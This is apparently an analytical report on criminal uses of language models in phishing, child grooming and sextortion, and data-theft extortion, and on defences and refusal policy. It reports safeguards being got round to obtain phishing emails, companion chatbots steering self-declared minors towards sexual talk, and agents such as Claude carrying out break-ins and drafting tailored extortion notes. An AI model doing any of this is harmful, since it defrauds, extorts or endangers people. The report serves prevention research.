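The tie between AI and the experts is limited evidence that they perform equally well. Each group had about 25 people, so the true click rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the software wrote a separate one for each person. The ordinary email was also a single message, and click rates depend heavily on the message. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) cites an experiment on 7,225 undergraduates in which one message drew clicks from 37.3 percent of recipients, against an average of 13.3 percent.

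When the researchers did the work by hand for four targets, they spent about 23 minutes per target on research and 10 on writing. Research therefore took about 70 percent of the human time, and the models never refused to do it. The automated version cost about four cents per email, and its profiles were accurate and useful in 88 percent of cases.

A journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), reports on the same 101 people, so it isn't an independent replication.

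*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes a phishing test on 108 older people, run with Reuters. The participants were unpaid volunteers, recruited through a seniors' community and a computer club in California, who had agreed to take part in a behavioural study on emails. Each received one to three messages written by chatbots. Twelve people (11 percent) clicked on a link, which took them to a page explaining the study.

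The paper describes these twelve as "compromised", but the researchers took no money or bank details from anyone. They sent 268 emails, so about 4.5 percent succeeded. The test had no comparison group, so it shows that chatbot-written messages can deceive older people, but not whether they do so better than ordinary scam emails.

According to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, five of the nine emails drew clicks, and none of those five came from ChatGPT or DeepSeek. Nine emails provide only weak evidence about which model writes the most persuasive fraud.

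### A larger test in 2026

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, run as part of compulsory security training at TU Braunschweig, a German university. The administration and staff council approved the training, but the 7,741 employees did not consent individually. They knew a phishing exercise was coming, but not exactly when.

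The researchers ran small open-weight models on their own computers. For each employee with public information online, the software searched the web, then wrote a profile and an email. A senior researcher also wrote 100 emails by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Other employees received one of two generic messages.

The models' tailored emails drew clicks from 10.0 percent of recipients and the handwritten ones from 24.2 percent. The generic emails managed 3.7 percent when a model wrote them and 4.1 percent when a person did. (The 10.0 percent is a share of emails sent, while the other rates are shares of emails delivered. On the same basis it would be 10.4 percent.)

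Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring by models almost triples the click rate. But most people who received a generic email had no public information online, and they may differ in other ways from those who received tailored ones. The researchers also sent generic emails to some people who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Public information about the recipient | Tailored by models | Generic, by a model | Generic, by a person |
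|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | Not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Averaging the first three rows gives about 10.4 percent for tailored emails and 5.9 percent for generic ones, so tailoring less than doubled the rate. This estimate is rough because each generic group in those rows had only about 100 people.

Tailoring hardly helped with people who had a lot of information online. Czybik and colleagues found that models given more material paraphrased more and kept fewer specific details. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge simulated phishing emails that GPT-4o had written from details about their jobs. Each added level of detail raised by 28 percent the odds that workers said they would click, but wrong or vague details made them suspicious.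 The workers knew that the emails were fake, so their answers are weaker evidence than real clicks.

How much automation helps an offender depends on the type of fraud. Writing by hand to all 3,310 people in the tailored group, at seven minutes each, would take 386 hours and produce about 800 clicks if the human success rate held. The models produced 330 clicks for roughly $100. An offender who wants as many passwords as possible would probably choose the models.

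In CEO fraud, seven minutes or even several hours of research is not much work when the request is for €91,147. An offender with a few valuable targets has little reason to accept a less persuasive email to save time. Automation may matter more when it makes smaller companies worth targeting, or when it helps an offender who can't write convincingly in the target's language.

Neither Francia's survey nor the German experiment used one of 2026's leading models. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written messages based on social media data as realistic and not very suspicious, but this study also measured ratings. No published field experiment appears to have sent messages written by a current leading model to people's real inboxes. Such a model would probably do better than the small ones in the German experiment, since a limited trial with ChatGPT in that experiment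 produced better profiles.

### Between the click and the loss

If a phishing email aims to steal a password, the recipient still has to type the password into a fake page. The offender may then need a second proof of identity, such as a code from the recipient's phone, to get into the account. Once in, the offender has to find something of value there or use the account to deceive someone else.

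Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10 percent of recipients click, 40 percent of those enter a password, 30 percent of the passwords open an account, and a tenth of those accounts lead to a theft. The offender then succeeds with

0.10 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.0012

of the recipients, or 12 in 10,000. A better email that doubles the click rate would double this figure only if the extra people who clicked were just as likely to enter a password. If the company's second identity check becomes harder to defeat, the number of thefts falls whichever email the offender uses.

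*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) comes closer to measuring harm. Its experiments covered roughly 9,000 employees at an American university, and the researchers questioned 34 people who had gone on to enter data. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, also describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that supports measuring leaked passwords and reports to security staff as well as clicks.

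CEO fraud may not involve a link. The employee must believe the request and have the authority to pay, and the bank must carry out the transfer. Some companies also require a second employee to approve it. The company may still notice the fraud in time for the bank to stop the money. One person who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's test, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank declined the payment.

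The Dutch records do include payment, and 11 percent of the CEO frauds in the sample succeeded. But the records cover only attempts that a business noticed and reported, so the success rate for all such emails could be quite different.

### Where offenders have used models

Offenders have used models to select targets before sending a first message and to make false identities more convincing. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a user of a Russian-language hacking forum who connected Claude to logs that malicious software had stolen from victims' computers. Claude sorted the websites each person had visited, ranked the person's interests and built a behavioural profile. This is labour uplift at the stage of target selection, because the offender already had the data but would have been slow to read through it by hand. Anthropic doesn't say how many people the offender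 profiled or whether any of them lost money.

The same report mentions that Anthropic found a service that sold synthetic identities, which usually combine real and invented personal details. An offender might use one to open an account to receive money. The report's description of the methods repeats the text of a separate case about stolen payment cards, so it doesn't show what Claude did for the service or how well the identities worked.

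The Cambodian group behind the operation OpenAI named "False Witness" invented at least six law firms and offered to recover fraud victims' money. It used ChatGPT to translate messages and to make false attorney registrations and bar association membership cards. Its fake confidentiality agreements discouraged victims from asking anyone else for help. The group then demanded fees and deposits before any supposed recovery.

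The forged documents made the impersonation more convincing, but an outsider could still check the firms' claims. OpenAI's investigators found no evidence that the firms had state licences, and some of their street addresses did not appear to exist. A victim who looked up the lawyer in an official register, instead of relying on the card, might have discovered the fraud before paying.

### What a refusal can reach

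The same emailed request to pay a supplier today could come from the chief executive or from a fraudster. Heiding and colleagues argue that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intention. In their experiment, most models refused openly criminal requests, but the researchers easily got the same kind of email by other means. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, models likewise gave more help with CEO impersonation than with romance scams or identity theft.

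Information about the sender can sometimes expose a phishing email whose text looks legitimate. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet emails with their subject lines and sender addresses. It identified 97.25 percent of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the true rate of false alarms could plausibly be as high as 15 percent. And a model that an offender asks to draft a message may never be given the sender's address.

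The German experiment gives a rough idea of how much reliable refusals by commercial chatbots would reduce clicks on phishing emails. Its small, privately run models reached a click rate of 10 percent, and such refusals would not have affected them. Suppose a leading chatbot could match the human writer's 24 percent. If every comparable chatbot refused, an offender who fell back on the small models would lose more than half the clicks. An offender with only a few targets could write the emails by hand and might lose almost none.

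Refusals are more promising where the material looks criminal. Few people have a lawful reason to turn stolen browsing logs into profiles of potential victims, or to produce a bar association card for an invented lawyer. Some security researchers analyse stolen data, so refusing these requests would still block some legitimate ones, but far fewer than refusing to write payment reminders would.

### Checking the sender and calling back

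Heiding and Lermen consider cryptographic sender authentication a more robust defence than judging the text. For email, the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @) usually publishes a key. The owner's mail server signs outgoing messages, and the recipient's server checks the signature with that key. An offender who merely puts the company's real address on a message can't produce a valid signature, however well a model has written the email.

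An offender can pass email authentication by registering a similar-looking domain and signing messages from it correctly, because the check confirms only the domain, not that the chief executive is writing. Heiding and Lermen suggest requiring people to prove their identity before they buy a domain, which would make this harder.

A message sent from a stolen mailbox can also pass every check on the sender. LSE's guidance on business email compromise describes offenders who quietly take over an account and study the organisation before they act. The offender can learn from real correspondence how the executive writes and who handles payments, which leaves less for a language model to add.

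A call-back check covers both gaps because it doesn't rely on email. eWeek recommends that employees confirm unexpected payments by phoning the executive on a number the company already holds, never one from the email. This last condition matters because in some of the Dutch cases, the fraudster invited the employee to verify the transaction with a law firm that was part of the fraud.

The check also relies on telephone contact, which the Dutch fraudsters tried hard to avoid. Only about 5 percent of the CEO frauds involved it, and offenders often claimed to be in a meeting or to have lost their phone. During a call, the employee can ask questions and the company can check the number.

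Checking payments by phone slows ordinary work, because someone must call the executive and the payment waits until the executive answers. A company can limit the delay by checking only unexpected payments or new bank details. It also needs to protect employees who insist on the rule. eWeek advises getting the chief executive and finance director to agree in advance not to punish anyone for refusing to break it. Without that promise, an employee may fear annoying the boss more than paying an impostor.

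Employees can call back to verify a payment request regardless of which model the offender used, if any, though none of these experiments measures how many fraudulent payments this prevents. A bank delay can provide another chance to discover the fraud after the employee has approved the transfer.

An offender would need tools other than text models to imitate an executive's voice or face in a live conversation. Voice imitation could let an offender make the phone call that the Dutch fraudsters avoided, and video imitation could help stage a fake meeting. An incoming call is therefore weak proof of identity, even when the voice is familiar. An employee who hangs up and dials the number on file should still reach the real executive, unless the offender has also taken control of the phone line.

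## Grooming and sexual extortion of children

Grooming means gaining a child's trust in order to abuse the child sexually, online or in person. The child may not suspect anything, and has no check like that of an employee who can phone the chief executive about a doubtful payment request. In sexual extortion, or "sextortion", an offender threatens to share a sexual image of the victim unless the victim sends money or more images. Both crimes involve conversation, so a language model could plausibly help with them. Offenders' use of AI-generated images is well documented, but there is far less evidence that they use text models for these crimes than for fraud.

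### O'Connell's sequence and the chat logs

In 2003 Rachel O'Connell proposed a seven-stage sequence that became one of the most cited models of online grooming. The table lists O'Connell's names for the stages beside plainer ones.

| Stage | O'Connell's name | What the offender gains |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Not a separate stage | Contact with a child |
| Trust | Friendship forming, relationship forming | The child's confidence |
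| Isolation | Exclusivity | A relationship the child treats as special |
| Sexualisation | Sexual stage | Sexual conversation, images or a meeting |
| Coercion | Hit and run | Compliance through pressure, or a quick exit |
| Concealment | Risk assessment, damage limitation | A lower chance that anyone finds out |

Concealment appears twice in O'Connell's order, because risk assessment comes before the sexual stage and damage limitation after it.

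Later studies of chat logs found that many offenders do not keep to this order, so parents and moderators may have less time to notice a new friendship and step in. *The Relevance of Targets' Sexual Knowledge* (2023) summarises this research. Studies from 2012 and 2017 found that sexual content came fairly early. In a 2019 study, some offenders spent time building rapport, while others were blunt and sexual almost from the start. Another group of researchers reduced the process to three phases (rapport, sexual content and assessment of the child) and found that the time an offender spends on each depends on the motive. Offenders also return to sexual topics repeatedly.

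Most of these logs come from the police or from volunteers who pose as children to catch offenders, so the logs over-represent people who got caught. Those offenders may be less patient than the ones who are not caught.

### Decoys in 23 chatrooms

The experiment avoided this problem by observing offenders as they acted. Between February and May 2022, the researchers placed two decoy chatbots, each posing as a 13-year-old girl, in 23 chatrooms for teenagers. The decoys never started a conversation, and they continued one only if the other person claimed to be 18 or over. They ran on a fixed script and were much simpler than a language model. When a decoy could not classify a message, it alerted a researcher, who wrote the reply.

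The decoys recorded 319 grooming conversations. On average, the adult introduced sexual content after 16 minutes, and the whole conversation lasted 38.

If a moderator takes an hour to get to a report, the typical conversation will therefore already be over. Measures that act automatically, or before contact begins, have a better chance of stopping it. In all 319 cases the adult wrote first, so a rule that stopped adults from messaging children they didn't know would have blocked them all, provided the chatroom's operator could tell which users were adults.

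One decoy showed that it understood sexual remarks, and the other did not. The odds that the adult carried on were about twice as high with the first decoy (odds ratio 2.03), and its conversations averaged 46 minutes, compared with 32 for the other. Understanding what an adult wants therefore doesn't protect a child by itself, and lessons about grooming probably also need to cover how to leave and whom to tell. The experiment can't show how well leaving or objecting works, because neither decoy's scripted reply was an objection.

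The averages exclude adults who pretended to be teenagers, and these adults may take longer because they have to establish a false identity. Each session lasted three hours, as did the longest conversation, so some conversations may have been cut short. Other studies describe grooming that lasted for weeks. The averages still suggest that some offenders are very fast, and that a system designed only for slow ones will miss them.

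### What friendly language hides

Broome, Izura and Davies (2024) of Swansea University, in *An investigation of the linguistic and deceptive characteristics of online grooming types*, analysed the language of 57 chat logs to find out whether adults who seek intimacy write differently from adults who seek sex. The two groups may have had different intentions, but adults in both formed positive and apparently authentic bonds with their victims and tried to find children who suited their goal.

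This makes grooming hard to detect early from wording alone. The filters that Gressel and colleagues tested on romance scams failed for a similar reason. A platform has other information, such as the ages on the two accounts and whether the adult has contacted many children who don't know each other, but a developer whose model drafts a single friendly message has none of it.

The Swansea study is also relevant to whether offenders would want a model to hold the conversation for them. Fraud groups treat conversation as work and would gladly do less of it. But for an adult who seeks intimacy with a child, the conversation is probably part of the goal, so they would lose some of what they want by handing it to a model. This is an inference from the offenders' goals, and nobody appears to have tested it.

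### How extortion for money shortens the script

An offender who wants money needs a child's trust only long enough to get an image. The script then moves straight to coercion and payment. The offender may do little to isolate the child, because the threat itself can frighten the child into silence. Some girls who reported altered images of themselves to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them removed, were terrified that their parents or classmates would see the images.

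A fabricated image can shorten the script further. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) explains that, with AI, an extortionist no longer has to obtain an intimate image from the child. The offender can then move almost directly from access to coercion. In Cornish's terms, image generation adds another route through the script, which skips the stages at which a child might grow suspicious or decide not to send anything.

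An offender who demands money needs somewhere to receive it, as in fraud, and a payment company may notice the payment. This creates an opportunity for prevention that other grooming lacks.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* announced in 2026 that extortion reports to Report Remove, a service for children, had already passed the total for 2025. Boys were the victims in 95 percent of these reports, while girls appeared in 97 percent of the illegal AI images the foundation assessed in 2025. The two problems mostly affect different children, so a rise in AI images is poor evidence of a rise in financial extortion.

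### Images: strong evidence

In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. The foundation placed 65 percent of these videos in Category A, the most severe class in British law, compared with 43 percent of the other criminal videos it saw.

The increase continued in 2026. Internet Watch Foundation analysts found more AI images of child sexual abuse in the first half of the year than in all of 2025 (*IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*). Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports 6,310 images for the first half of 2026 and 4,512 for 2025, excluding videos.

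Such figures partly reflect how the foundation works. It searches for material as well as receiving reports, so a change in where analysts look can change the count. Analysts also label an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this, so the most realistic images may be counted as non-AI material. AI material remains a fairly small share of what the foundation handles. In 2025 it confirmed 311,610 reports of all kinds, but this total is not directly comparable with the AI figures because one report can contain many images.

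A study by UNICEF and others in 11 countries suggests that the problem extends far beyond the cases analysts find. The study estimated from children's own accounts that at least 1.2 million children's images had been turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year.

Police have also documented the trade in AI-generated images. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation, describes a 2025 operation across 19 countries that identified nearly 300 users of one network. A second operation, in July 2026, led to 28 arrests in seven European countries.

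### Text: expectation and a few adjacent cases

Wolbers, Cubitt and Cahill (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and child sexual abuse*, searched for empirical research published between January 2010 and March 2024 and found 33 studies. All examined how AI could detect or investigate abuse, and none examined how offenders use it. Wolbers and colleagues thought too little time had passed for such research to appear, because reports of misuse had begun only in 2023.

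More evidence has appeared since then, but little of it concerns conversations with real children. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation have seen offenders on dark-web forums discuss getting technical help with image tools from mainstream chatbots, which is information uplift for making images. The analysts have also found chatbots that present themselves as children and invite users to act out abuse. Over two months in 2025, the analysts acted on 17 reports of AI-generated abuse images on one website that hosted such chatbots. The foundation worries that these chatbots make abuse seem normal, but it doesn't show that their users went on to approach a child.

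Even with no human offender involved, some companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, have steered users who said they were minors towards sexual conversation. The foundation compares this to grooming and suggests that it may leave children more vulnerable to abuse by adults. Preventing such conversations is mainly up to the company that runs the chatbot, which can change how it behaves.

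Claims that offenders automate the grooming of real children are mostly based on expectation. The Global Initiative states that AI lets offenders automate grooming across languages and platforms, but describes no case. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet on abuse material states that offenders use AI imagery to groom and blackmail children. The foundation's reports from girls support the blackmail claim, but the factsheet gives no example of grooming, and its claim is about images rather than automation.

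The company investigations of romance scams, which offer the best view of how offenders use chatbots, concerned adult victims.

The expectation is still reasonable, because workers in scam compounds already use models for similar conversations. Extortion groups that contact large numbers of teenagers for money resemble fraud groups, so they seem more likely to adopt models than are offenders who want the relationship itself. But extortion conversations can be short, which limits how much work a model saves.

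Cases may also go undocumented because a child or police officer who sees the messages usually can't tell whether a model wrote them. Gressel and colleagues learned about the use of ChatGPT in the compounds by interviewing the workers. Police could get similar evidence by checking suspects' chatbot accounts when they seize phones, and by recording whether a model drafted, translated or sent the messages.

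### Refusing a request and reporting the user

Chatbot refusals work best when a request is openly about sexual content involving a child. They are much less effective when an offender is trying to gain a child's trust, because the messages requested may look like any other friendly messages. Refusing to give advice on extortion also does little to hinder offenders who can get written guidance elsewhere, such as the long manual on extorting children that the Internet Watch Foundation found in 2024.

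In the United States, online companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material they find on their services to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. A report can still lead to an arrest after the offender has switched to another model, and it may identify a child in danger now.

There is some evidence that offenders fear monitoring. The Internet Watch Foundation observed that users of dark-web forums were mostly unwilling to use Grok, a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, because they saw a serious risk of identification and arrest. This is a qualitative observation about a self-selected group, but it suggests that monitoring deters people whom a refusal alone would not.

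Some offenders will turn to open-weight models, which they can run without anyone watching. The foundation notes that many of these models require more technical skill to install. Newer tools are making the switch easier by combining functions that used to need several programs.

### Limits on contact

Platforms can prevent adults from messaging children they don't already know. This acts at the access stage, before the 16 minutes begin, and works the same whether a person or a model wrote the message. However, it requires the platform to know users' ages. An adult who registers as a teenager gets past the rule, and an anonymous chatroom may have no ages to check.

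Removing known offenders is a related measure. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, finalised rules in November. If Parliament approves them, platforms that host users' content will have to permanently ban adults they discover grooming children or sharing abuse material, with exceptions, including for victims. The requirement would start in February 2027.

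Banning an offender can protect other children, but only after someone has discovered the grooming. Ofcom said it was highly confident only in tools that detect abuse images, so discovering grooming conversations will probably depend heavily on reports from children and other users. A banned adult may also open another account, and even a permanent ban does little if the platform cannot recognise them when they return.

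No one seems to have published an estimate of how much contact limits or permanent bans reduce grooming. A useful evaluation would compare how many children receive unwanted sexual messages before and after a platform changes its settings, and check whether the adults who sent them move to other platforms. Counting banned accounts would not measure either outcome.

### Nudity warnings

Software on a phone or in a messaging app can recognise a nude image and either warn the child before they send it or block it. A warning gives the child a chance to reconsider at the sexualisation stage. It may be especially useful against financial extortion, because the offender usually needs an image to make a threat.

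A warning can't help when the offender fabricates the image. Altered or manipulated images featured in 21 percent of the reports of sexual imagery that British children made to Report Remove. A warning might have helped in at most the other 79 percent, because not every report involves extortion, somebody else may have taken the picture, and some children will dismiss the warning. No published trial appears to show how many extortion cases such warnings prevent.

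The Internet Watch Foundation wants nudity-blocking technology introduced quickly. Ofcom has told campaigners that the Online Safety Act gives it no power to regulate devices. It could still order a company to use accredited software to find illegal abuse images, including in private messages, but it has not announced any accredited tools. Privacy campaigners object that scanning on a phone undermines encrypted messaging. A warning shown only on the child's own phone raises fewer privacy problems than a system that reports what it finds.

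### Quick ways to report

Report Remove lets a child in Britain anonymously report a sexual image of themselves by creating an account with the counselling service Childline. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation then assess the image and work to have it taken down. In situational prevention terms, quick removal reduces the offender's reward, because a threat to publish is weaker when copies are soon taken down. Removal cannot stop an offender from sending the image directly to a parent or friend.

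By early October 2026, the service had received 420 reports of images that children believed someone had faked or altered to look explicit, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026). The increase could mean more abuse, wider knowledge of the service, or both. Measuring the service's effect would require data on how long removal takes and how often the threats then stop.

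Of these measures, image detection by platforms has the clearest figure. According to the Global Initiative, legal uncertainty in the European Union disrupted companies' voluntary scanning of messages in 2021, and reports of abuse material fell by 58 percent. The legal basis for scanning lapsed again in April 2026, before the European Parliament allowed it to continue in July with amendments. The 2021 fall shows how many reports depended on scanning, but not whether abuse changed or how many of the missing reports would have led the police to a child.

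### Testing models lawfully

For years, developers could not properly check whether their safeguards against abuse imagery worked, because creating such imagery is a crime even in a test. Most relied on indirect and imperfect methods, according to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. The same law restricted outsiders such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which could not test whether the chatbots had generated the abuse images it found on the chatbot website.

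The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law in April, lets ministers make regulations that give approved testers a defence to certain offences. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explains that the regulations can set conditions on testing, allow ministers to suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions. It also explains that Parliament must approve the regulations, so the Act alone does not authorise anyone to start testing.

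The power originally covered only tools for generating abuse images. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) explained that the government was extending it to other kinds of child sexual abuse, such as advice on grooming techniques. The Act's list of offences, in force since 29 June 2026, therefore includes possessing written guidance on abusing children. A separate offence of making or supplying an AI tool designed to create abuse images did not take effect on that date.

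Authorised tests of text models should mostly reveal information uplift. Testers could check whether a model gives guidance that would be illegal to possess, but to estimate uplift they would also have to compare that guidance with the manuals already in circulation. These tests would have more difficulty covering how much of the work of a grooming conversation a model could do, because the early messages are not prohibited material. Researchers could probably have studied that stage lawfully all along, with adult volunteers and no sexual content, much as Gressel and colleagues did for romance scams.

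AISI has also published a safety protocol with Thorn, an American child-safety organisation. It gives developers design principles that make a model harder to prompt or adapt into producing abuse material. It suggests that platforms hosting downloadable models monitor misuse, control access and have a process for responding. It also names unsolved problems, such as reliably finding abuse images in training data.

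The protocol is guidance that AISI can only encourage organisations to adopt. Including hosting platforms is sensible because they may be the last organisations able to withhold an open-weight model or an altered version of it. AISI acknowledges that checks before release cannot fully prevent misuse, especially of models that offenders run on their own computers. It is now mapping how offenders create, exchange and use AI-generated material to find the best points to intervene. This is close to writing a crime script, although for images rather than grooming.

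### Why refuse when the uplift is small?

Strict refusal can be justified here even if the average offender gains very little from a model. The expected harm is the number of offenders who would use an answer, multiplied by the increase in the chance of abuse and by the severity of that abuse. When the abuse is very severe, even a small increase in its likelihood matters. Developers also have little reason to be confident that the increase is small, because the law has made much of the testing impossible.

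Developers have a further reason to refuse requests for sexual images of children, because the output is itself abuse material and may show a real child. A refusal at least keeps the developer from producing it, even if the offender later gets a similar image elsewhere.

How broad a refusal should be depends on more than the severity of the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model receives 1,000 requests for help with abusing a child, ten of them from people with a lawful purpose. It also receives a million requests that merely discuss abuse, 100 of them from offenders. Assume that each answer to an offender adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that a child is abused, after accounting for help the offender could get elsewhere.

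| | Requests for help with abuse | Requests that discuss abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from offenders | 990 | 100 |
| Lawful requests | 10 | 999,900 |
| Cases prevented by refusing all | About 1 | 0.1 |
| Lawful requests refused per case prevented | About 10 | About 10 million |

Almost anyone would accept ten refusals to protect one child, but ten million would be much harder to accept, because many of the people refused would be trying to protect children themselves or recover from abuse. The second column probably also overstates the benefit, since an offender gains less from a general discussion than from direct help.

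Social workers have to summarise disclosures, teachers want to know the warning signs, moderators may ask whether a conversation looks like grooming, and parents may paste in messages from a child's phone. They all use words that a crude filter associates with the crime. Explaining their job may not help. Campbell and colleagues found that models were more likely to refuse security workers who said their work was authorised.

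To get advice or write a statement, survivors may have to describe what happened. A model's refusal could seem to confirm that abuse can't be talked about, which is what some offenders want a child to believe. No published study appears to have measured how often models refuse survivors' requests. A model can decline to write sexual content about a child and still discuss a survivor's experience, explain how to report abuse, and help the survivor organize their account.

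Mistaken reports do more harm than mistaken refusals. If a chatbot refuses to help a survivor of abuse, they can try another service, but if the company reports them, they may have to explain a private account of that abuse to the police. Developers can make mistaken reports less likely by having a trained person read the conversation before reporting it, although the survivor may not want a stranger to read it either.

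## Data theft and extortion of organisations

Criminals also extort organisations by threatening to publish private information. The threat resembles the one in sexual extortion, but the offender usually has to break into a computer system to get the material. Ransomware groups originally locked an organisation's files and sold it the key. Some now also copy the files and threaten to publish them, and others skip the locking. The offenders then have to search records that may run to a terabyte, work out what the organisation would pay to keep them private, and negotiate. Language models can help with all three tasks, and in two cases described by Anthropic they also carried out much of the break-in.

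### From break-in to laundered money

*Your files have been encrypted* (Matthijsse and colleagues, 2023) bases a crime script of ransomware on 44 court documents and interviews with ten experts. The groups it describes outsource parts of the process and sometimes offer victims customer service. *Ransomware* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2022) uses a ten-step script to organise 453 Dutch police reports. Removing the file-locking steps leaves roughly eight stages for data extortion. The last column of the table relies mostly on *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023), which analyses the ransomware group Conti's leaked chats from 2020 to 2022.

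| Stage | What the offender gains | What it took before agents |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A way into the organisation's systems | Skilled staff, or a broker who sells access |
| Search | Knowledge of where the valuable records are | Skilled staff working through the network |
| Theft | A copy of the records | The same staff |
| Valuation | An estimate of what the victim can and will pay | Researchers who study victims' finances |
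| Demand | A threat, a price and a deadline | A standard or personalised note |
| Negotiation | An agreed price | Someone to exchange messages with the victim |
| Payment | Cryptocurrency | An address to receive it |
| Laundering | Money the offender can safely spend | Currency exchanges, services that hide where money came from, or mules |

An offender who only steals data may keep more of the money than one who also locks files, because they don't need to rent ransomware. Developers often rent it out for a share of the ransom. In the Conti payments whose split Gray and colleagues could trace, the core group most often kept 20 percent.

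Stealing data also gets around the victim's best defence, backups, which can restore locked files but can't stop anyone from publishing a copy. In *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) studied 481 attacks from the files of the police and a company that helps victims respond. They found that organisations with fully recoverable backups were much less likely to pay.

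### What the stolen files reveal about price

One Conti manager budgeted $9,000 a month for four people who researched victims using public information. According to the security company Trend Micro, this team profiled potential victims and tracked their finances. At that rate, the team would have cost about $180,000 over the roughly 20 months that the chats cover. Gray and colleagues identified $77.9 million in known and likely ransom payments to Conti, so replacing the researchers with a model would have saved the group very little relative to its income. A model would be much more useful to someone who works alone and has no researchers.

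Stolen files contain information that public sources lack. For example, a bank statement can show that a victim has the money for a ransom it claims it can't afford. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025), a mathematical analysis of the bargaining, stresses the victim's reservation value, the most it would pay. The victim does better if the offender doesn't know this figure, and a language model that quickly reads stolen budgets could help the offender estimate it. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (2021) also argues that offenders need an accurate estimate of what the files are worth.

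Evidence from real negotiations is less clear. In 237 transcripts, Meurs and colleagues found that victims who exchanged more messages with the offender were more likely to get a discount. But after the researchers controlled for how much the two sides had interacted, the size of the discount made no clear difference to whether victims paid. Setting the right price may therefore matter less than finding a victim who will keep talking.

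Bargaining takes time and skill that an offender could spend on other victims. Meurs and colleagues therefore expect offenders to bargain with rich organisations and to give poorer ones a low, fixed price. If a language model handled the messages, bargaining with poorer victims could become worthwhile. The model might not shorten negotiations much, though. CyberScoop reports that Black Basta, another group whose chats leaked, let negotiations run for up to two weeks to increase the pressure.

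### Two operations that used agents

In August 2025 Anthropic described an offender who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The targets included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The offender copied data, threatened to publish it and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more. Anthropic writes that the operation "potentially" affected these organisations, so some may not have lost data or received a demand.

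Anthropic's September 2026 report covers several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data in bulk and threatening to leak it. One affiliate broke into a company that provides online software to businesses and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic states that "AI agents performed nearly all of the work."

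The table shows who did what at each stage, as far as Anthropic reports it.

| Stage | August 2025 | The 2026 breach that reached 200 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The offender supplied preferred methods; the model looked for weak points and helped with the break-in | Agents did nearly all the work; people probably chose the target |
| Search | The model found the important systems | Agents |
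| Theft | The model extracted records and helped decide which to take | Agents; people probably reviewed the results |
| Valuation | The model analysed victims' finances and set amounts | Unknown |
| Demand | The model drafted the notes | Unknown |
| Negotiation | Unknown | Unknown |
| Payment | Unknown | Unknown |
| Laundering | Unknown | Unknown |

The last column includes "probably" because Anthropic describes the human role across its cyber cases, not in this breach specifically. In most of those cases, people set the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken. They often didn't understand the systems they were stealing from and left the details to the model.

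Claude tailored the 2025 notes to each victim. They included the organisation's own financial figures and number of employees, threats based on its industry's regulations, and deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. Claude also drew up "profit plans" that listed other ways to make money from the data, such as selling it to other criminals or extorting individuals who appeared in it. If an organisation refuses to pay, its donors or patients may therefore still become victims.

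Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid a ransom in either case. The demands in the 2025 case are a poor guide to the offender's income, since many victims refuse to pay and others bargain. Meurs and colleagues mention anecdotal reports of discounts between 50 and 90 percent, which would reduce a $500,000 demand to between $50,000 and $250,000. Anthropic describes the amounts Claude calculated as "optimal", but nobody can check this without payment records.

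The only payments described for the ShinyHunters affiliates are two bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report security flaws. One attacker claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from companies they had also broken into and extorted.

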